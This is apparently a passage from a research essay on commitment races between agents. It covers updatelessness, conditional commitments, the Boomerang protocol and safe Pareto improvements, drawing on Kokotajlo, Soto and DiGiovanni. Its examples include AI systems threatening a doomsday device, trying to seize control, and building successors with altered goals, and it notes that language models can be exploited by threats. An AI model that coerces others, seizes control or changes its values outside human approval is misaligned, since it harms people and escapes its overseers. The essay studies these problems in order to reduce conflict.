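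Kokotajlo thought several things favoured the defenders. Bullying is worthwhile if most other agents are best-responders, but it wastes resources and starts fights if many of them have defences. It may even cause others to unite against the bully. An agent that understands this also has a reason to stop being a best-responder. Most agents don't start out as best-responders anyway, since evolution and culture have given people anger, pride and ideas of fairness, and AI systems may acquire similar defences from whatever shapes them.

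But an early AI system may lack them. Experts asked for a theory of rationality would probably offer a standard one, which tells an agent to choose its best response, and developers might build that into a system. A system might also pick up the idea from its surroundings. Best-responding works well when an agent acts alone and in many dealings with others, so its weakness could go unnoticed. By the time the system could redesign itself, it might already be taking other agents' commitments into account. The experiments on adaptive algorithms and language models showed that opponents can already exploit some systems.

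Another participant doubted that AI systems would be much better at this than people, especially if they learn from people or defer to them. Kokotajlo answered that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is fairly rare because governments suppress it. If so, the state is people's main protection, since their families would yield. The other participant feared that exploitation by a superintelligence could be much worse, because it could demand that its victims build an AI that served it and then let that AI take over.

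### Too simple to threaten, or too stubborn

An agent's vulnerability to a threat depends on whether the threat would change what it does and whether the threatener knows this in time, not on how intelligent the agent is. Schelling's adversary who can't understand a threat is safe from it, and so is an agent that understands the threat and refuses. Nobody can get more than $5 out of a one-line program that always claims $5, even though the program understands nothing. Brams's omniscient driver loses in Chicken because he makes the best response to what he foresees.

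| Target | What deters the threatener | What happens if she is wrong about the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Can't take in the threat** | She knows, before committing, that the threat won't register | She commits anyway, and both are likely to lose |
| **Understands and refuses** | She knows, before committing, that the target will refuse often enough | She commits anyway, and both lose whenever the target refuses |
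| **Understands and yields** | She wrongly believes that the target won't notice or will refuse | She makes no threat, although one would have worked |

An agent that would yield to a threat is therefore safe only while others believe it wouldn't. Once Ann learns that it is bluffing, she can threaten it and win.

It may be obvious that a small child or a one-line program won't understand a threat, but a policy of refusing is harder to recognise, because an agent that would yield also has reason to claim that it would refuse. Parfit accepts that it would be best to seem like a threat-ignorer while remaining ready to give in. Greater intelligence can make the problem worse, since a cleverer agent is better at pretending and harder to predict. A refuser therefore needs a convincing record of refusing, or code that others can read and understand.

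But a refuser gives up less than an agent that can't understand threats, because it can still respond to useful warnings if it can tell them apart from threats.

An agent that would normally yield can sometimes make itself unable to respond to threats. In a case Parfit names after Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and no threat can then make him open it. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, which Parfit considers irrational even though taking the drug was rational. The man doesn't have to do anything mad to convince the robber, as long as the robber sees him take the drug and knows what it does. If the robber didn't know that the man had taken the drug or what it did, he might start killing the children before he realised that doing so was useless.

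## Can an agent think first without being exploited?

A best-responder gives way to the commitments it learns about, while an agent that binds itself before thinking may crash because of something it could easily have found out. Some proposals for avoiding both dangers change how an agent reacts to what it learns, and others change the rules under which agents commit.

### Deciding in advance how to react

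An updateless agent sticks to the policy that looked best beforehand. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto discusses a bet on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, a best-responder keeps its money. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth $450 on average (0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100), and a policy of not paying was worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays, even without a contract that forces it to.

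Bob can use the same reasoning in Chicken. Before he looks at Ann's car, suppose he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that she is stubborn, meaning that she will bolt her wheel whatever his policy is. Otherwise she will find out his policy and bolt only if it benefits her. If he plans to swerve when he sees a bolt, Ann will bolt in either case and he will get −1. If he plans to go straight anyway, he gets −10 if she is stubborn and −0.1 from the ordinary game if she isn't, which averages about −0.3. So he plans to go straight. If Ann then arrives late, hoping to bolt her wheel and win, she learns his plan and doesn't bolt.

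This works only if Bob's earlier beliefs were roughly right. Refusing to swerve is the better policy when fewer than one driver in eleven is stubborn. If the true figure is three in ten, refusing gets him about −3.1 on average, while swerving would get him −1. When he meets a stubborn driver, he sees the bolt and knows that she can't turn, but his policy doesn't let him swerve, so they crash.

Refusing is risky even when Bob's estimate is right. If 2 per cent of drivers are stubborn, he crashes in about 3 per cent of meetings, including 1 per cent from the ordinary game. If a crash is fatal, he has less than a 5 per cent chance of surviving a hundred meetings, while a driver who always swerves for a bolt survives them all. Soto compares this to betting, where people who limit their stakes tend to outlast those who maximise their average winnings. But agents that always give way may lose so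 much to others that they don't last either, and he thinks it is unclear which kind competition would favour.

### What should an agent's actions depend on?

Soto argues that an updateless agent faces a difficult choice about which facts its actions should depend on. Depending on a fact helps when the fact is useful, but hurts when others can exploit the dependence. The agent can't escape this choice by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can influence the decision, and if it doesn't, the agent is following a policy it chose beforehand.

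For example, Bob may want to swerve if Ann's brakes fail by accident, even though he refuses to swerve for a bolt. Suppose accidents happen in 1 per cent of meetings. Swerving for them saves him 9 each time, or 0.09 per meeting on average. But if he can't tell a real failure from a staged one, Ann will stage one whenever she can, and he will get −1 instead of the −0.1 he would average by never swerving. The exception is worth making only if the chance that she can stage a failure is below about 10 per cent. Two equally intelligent drivers with different beliefs about that chance will adopt different policies.

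Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent should have no reason to avoid information, because it responds to new facts as its past self would have wanted. The only exception he allowed was a perverse opponent who punishes the agent merely for having learned something, and who loses by doing so.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn whatever they like. His concern was that an agent has to decide, before it knows whom it will meet, which actions will depend on which facts. Yudkowsky is right that Bob doesn't need a blindfold if he has a firm policy of refusing. But Bob still needs good beliefs when he adopts the policy, and he may have to form them by thinking about drivers like Ann.

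One commenter suggested letting actions depend on calculations but not on observations. An agent that followed this rule would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But it would do badly in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, where the strong agent calculates the prediction and then takes both boxes. In Chicken, it would refuse to swerve in response to a bolt it saw, but it would swerve if it had known Ann's program from the start and then worked out that her car would go straight.

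The commenter accepted this drawback, expecting such cases to be rare. Soto was less confident that other agents would refrain from exploiting such cases. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, since reading an answer off a pocket calculator seems to be a bit of both.

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. Soto points out that as a machine gets better at Go, it becomes easier for it to beat a human but not a copy of itself. Bargaining between equally capable agents may be similar, because each gets better at finding ways both to cooperate and to take more.

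### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent that commits early may also fail to think of a possibility at all, which is different from giving it too low a probability. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), distinguish two responses. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan when it thinks of a new possibility. An open-minded one works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the outset, then follows the policy that would have been best at that point, as far as its past actions allow.

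Their example is a version of Chicken in which one driver, Ann, predicts the policy of the other, Bob, and moves first. Bob sees her move before choosing his own. His payoff is −1 if he swerves while Ann goes straight, −10 if they crash, and 0 rather than 1 if he wins. A normal Ann goes straight only if she predicts that Bob will swerve for her, while a crazy Ann always goes straight. If Bob thinks she is crazy with probability p, his expected payoff is −10p if he refuses to swerve and −1 if he swerves for her, so he should swerve if p is above one in ten.

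Suppose it has never occurred to Bob that Ann might be crazy. He plans to go straight whatever she does, and expects her to foresee this and swerve. Instead she goes straight, and he realises that she may be crazy. If he is closed-minded, he keeps to his plan and they crash. If he is open-minded and decides he should have given this a 50 per cent probability, he swerves.

But if he decides that the right figure was 5 per cent, he still goes straight, because −0.5 was better than −1 from the outset. He remains updateless in this respect. He adds the new possibility to his earlier beliefs, but doesn't treat the fact that Ann is now driving towards him as a reason to raise its probability.

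An opponent can exploit this kind of open-mindedness. A normal Ann would swerve for a closed-minded driver. But if she foresees that Bob will settle on 50 per cent, she can go straight just to make him think of the crazy kind, and he will swerve.

Macé and colleagues also define an agent that revises its policy only when doing so wouldn't expose it to exploitation. In this example, that agent would keep going straight, even though its revised beliefs give this an expected payoff of −5, compared with −1 if it revised its policy. They prefer the agent that others can sometimes exploit.

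They leave open how an agent should choose its revised probabilities and when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. An agent might do so because others may find a closed-minded policy easier to predict, which would make the policy a more effective commitment. If that reason is strong enough, agents are again under pressure to commit early.

### Commitments with exceptions

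A more familiar safeguard is to make a commitment that applies unless certain facts hold. In the grain example, Bob insisted on at least 5 of the 10 tonnes and Ann on at least 6⅔. Suppose each had added an exception for people who sincerely hold another respectable theory of fairness, and had agreed in that case to toss a coin to choose between the two theories. They would avoid a war, and Ann would get 5⅚ tonnes on average and Bob 4⅙.

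One commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought conditional commitments could remove most of the danger of committing early. An agent can make its commitment depend on the information it has and add "unless I find an agent with commitment X", even before it has thought of any such agent. Other agents then have a reason to correct its mistakes.

Kokotajlo replied that a conditional commitment is still a commitment, and somebody has to choose the conditions. Thinking of the right exceptions could take a very long time. While Bob works on them, he might realise that a certain kind of agent will threaten him whatever he commits to. If he is a best-responder, he will add an exception for that agent, which amounts to giving in.

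People can also exploit exceptions. If Ann would have been content with 5 tonnes but reads Bob's coin-toss clause first, she can gain five-sixths of a tonne on average by claiming to believe in the other theory. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes a similar problem for two AI systems that each demand 60 per cent of a resource. They could promise to withdraw the demand if it clashed with the other's. But each might make its own demand unconditional for fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

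Another commenter proposed that the agent commit to a procedure and leave the details for later. The agent would agree on a shared model of the situation with whomever it meets, then apply a standard solution such as Nash's. It would follow this procedure unless the other side gave reasons that convinced a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that generates and examines arguments.

Kokotajlo liked the idea of the module, but thought it should reason about universal principles and natural points of agreement, not about which action now has the best expected outcome. Otherwise it would be as easy to bully as a best-responder. He also wanted a stronger reason to believe the commitment was safe, because several commitments that had seemed good to him turned out to be dangerous.

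An opponent may also not allow enough time to deliberate. A third commenter imagined an AI that is buying a used car and calls off the deal if the seller thinks for more than ten steps of computation. The seller could then use only the answers it had worked out beforehand.

### Choosing what to think about first

If some thoughts are more dangerous than others, an agent could postpone the dangerous ones. Kokotajlo suggested that it first study bargaining and commitment races in general, then adopt a policy with good properties, and then consider what particular opponents might do. Before that last step, it could learn from history, for example from cultures in which people swore binding oaths, or from ideas of fairness that worked between strangers with different customs.

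This would protect Bob from learning about Ann's commitments before he has decided how to respond to them. But general study can reveal them too. Without thinking about Ann in particular, he might work out that bolting early succeeds against best-responders, which tells him something about what she has probably done. Soto suggests that agents might notice that some areas of thought are usually safe to explore, though he doesn't expect a simple, perfect boundary between safe and unsafe areas.

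*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* makes a bolder version of this proposal. It claims that a superintelligence has plenty of time to think, because it only has to commit itself before it simulates the other agents and before its own thinking becomes too elaborate for them to simulate.

The post also describes how two such agents could divide a pie without looking at each other's claims. Suppose each claims 51 per cent. Each lets the other keep at most 49 per cent, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51. Each punishment leads to another, smaller one, until both end up with 47 per cent. Their claims exceeded the pie by 2 points, and they lose 6 points between them. If both claim 55 per cent and lower the other's maximum to 45, each ends up with 35. If both claim 60 and lower it to 40, each ends up with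 20. The method therefore limits the damage only when the misjudgement is small.

Its author later found a flaw. Bob could add an exception to his commitment, promising to give way to anyone who had bound themselves to take nearly everything without knowing that he would make this exception. The exception helps Bob when he meets such people, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become one, because it excludes those who acted on knowledge of it. But if other agents reason the same way, an agent that binds itself in ignorance to take nearly everything does well after all, and the race may return.

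### Delaying the moment when commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol is a proposed set of rules for making commitments through a shared system, such as a public computer network or an international body. The system records when each agent announces a commitment, but the commitment does not take effect immediately. The name refers to a driver who throws away her steering wheel and gets one chance to catch it when it comes back.

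Suppose the waiting period is one minute. Ann and Bob are driving towards each other, and they will meet in three minutes.

1. Ann announces after one second that she will go straight. Bob makes the same announcement a second later, before he has heard hers.
2. During the next minute, each sends the system a coded decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. The code works like a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the decision yet and its sender can't change it.
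3. Bob announced second, so he may make his decision depend on Ann's. He writes that he will withdraw if she keeps her commitment. Ann can't make her decision depend on his, and she writes that she will keep it.
4. After the minute is up, they reveal their decisions. Ann's commitment becomes binding and Bob withdraws his, so he swerves. He gets −1 and she gets +1, instead of −10 each.

The rules have to prevent new races during the waiting period. The length of the period is fixed, because if Ann could end hers early, both drivers would hurry to end theirs. Anyone who learns the other's decision too early can cancel the commitment, because otherwise Ann and Bob would race to prove to each other what they had written. Sending an envelope very quickly might also suggest that the sender has decided not to back down, so the designer considered banning envelopes until part of the period has passed.

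The delay also gives the drivers time to find a better deal. In the designer's example, swerving would take Bob through a hedge and give him a payoff of −20, while Ann would get 10 for winning. Bob proposes that they both stop and that he pay her 1 and declare her the braver driver. He would then get −1 and she would get 11. An extra rule lets Ann make her withdrawal conditional on Bob keeping this promise, even though he made it later.

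Under the protocol, Bob can still write that he will keep his commitment whatever Ann does, hoping that she will withdraw hers. Let q be the probability that he insists. With the usual payoffs, keeping her commitment is worth 1 − 11q to Ann and withdrawing it is worth −1, so she should withdraw if q is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Bob may also insist to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

Agents still race to make the first announcement, and the winner has the advantage, though the protocol makes losing less disastrous. The protocol fails if Ann can bolt her wheel outside the system, where nobody makes her wait. Its designer regards this as the hardest part, and suggests that agents might have to penalise those who commit themselves elsewhere. An agent that is already good at making binding threats would have little reason to join.

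### Revealing private information on conditions

Some conflicts happen because one side can't safely reveal private information about itself. Earlier work showed how computer agents that can inspect each other could use conditional commitments to cooperate in games like the prisoner's dilemma, when they know all the relevant facts. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends this approach to agents with private information, who can commit to disclose it only under certain conditions.

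Suppose Ann is suing Bob for $10, and a trial would cost each of them $1. She has secret evidence that gives her an 80 per cent chance of winning, so a trial would leave her with $7 of the $10 on average and him with $1. Bob thinks she is probably bluffing and offers only $1 to settle. If she showed him the evidence, his lawyers could prepare for it, and her chance of winning would fall to 50 per cent. A trial would then be worth only $4 to her, and he could settle for about that much. So she keeps the evidence secret and they go to trial.

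Both would do better if Ann could show Bob the evidence only after he had committed to paying $8 if it proved strong, because he could then no longer use what he learned against her. Bob would keep $2 instead of the $1 he expects from a trial, and Ann would get $8 instead of $7.

This doesn't settle how they share the gain. Any payment between $7 and $9 would leave both better off than a trial, so each has a reason to commit first to a favourable figure. It also wouldn't have stopped Ann from bolting her wheel in Chicken, where Bob already knows enough about her payoffs.

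### Making a clash less costly

The remaining approach is to reduce the damage if demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever the outcome would have been. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, favours this approach partly because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair.

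In one of its examples, two AI systems are negotiating over which values to build into a more powerful successor. The first system demands half the influence over those values. The second demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. Their demands are incompatible, so the device goes off.

Now suppose both systems keep their demands, but each adds a clause saying that if the demands clash and the other side has the same clause, it will try to seize control without using the device. One will probably lose that struggle, but both prefer it to destruction. If the demands don't clash, the clause changes nothing. The systems could similarly simulate a war and honour the result, as armies have sometimes let a duel between champions decide a battle.

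But a less destructive clash can make agents bargain harder. Suppose destruction is worth 0 to the first system, the struggle 30, half the influence 50, and giving in 20. The first system thinks that if it stands firm, the second will accept an even split with probability 1 − x and carry out its threat with probability x.

Without the clause, standing firm is worth 50(1 − x), so the first system should give in if x is above 0.6. With the clause, standing firm is worth at least 30, so the first system should never give in. The second system therefore has a reason to refuse the clause, because without it the first system might give in and leave the second with 80 per cent.

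The first system therefore has to show that the clause won't make it bargain harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two ways to define this condition. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. For example, an agent meets only the first, weaker condition if it demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded 50 per cent had it known that the other side would stay out. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary.

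DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each agent will want to use the same safe Pareto improvement, and none will end up worse off than if it had fully accepted the others' demands. The agents must commit independently of each other, be able to check how the others would have behaved in different circumstances, and hold certain beliefs about agents who refuse to join. Independence is doubtful in a commitment race, because one side may be able to influence the other by committing first. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without independence, but it still has to check this.

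An agent can also try to redirect threats by building a successor that cares slightly more about a new, otherwise unimportant goal than about the original one. If an opponent then carries out a threat against the new goal, the original goal is unharmed. This works only if the successor gives in to these threats as readily as the agent would have given in to threats against the original goal, because otherwise the opponent has no reason to change targets.

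Hasty commitments can rule out these methods. The Center gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could no longer adopt a substitute goal. A narrow exception might prevent this, but someone would have to think of it in time.

### Which proposals need the other side's cooperation?

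Bob doesn't need Ann's consent to adopt an updateless policy, revise it open-mindedly, put off thinking about her, or write exceptions into his own commitments. But an updateless policy of refusing deters her only if she can recognise it before she commits herself. Using a coin toss or a shared model of the situation requires her to accept the same procedure.

Conditional disclosure works only if both sides take part, because one must bind itself before the other reveals anything. The Boomerang protocol also needs a trusted system and enough other users to discourage commitments made elsewhere. Safe Pareto improvements usually need both sides to take part as well. One side can adopt a substitute goal alone, but the threatener still has to choose to threaten that goal instead of the original one.
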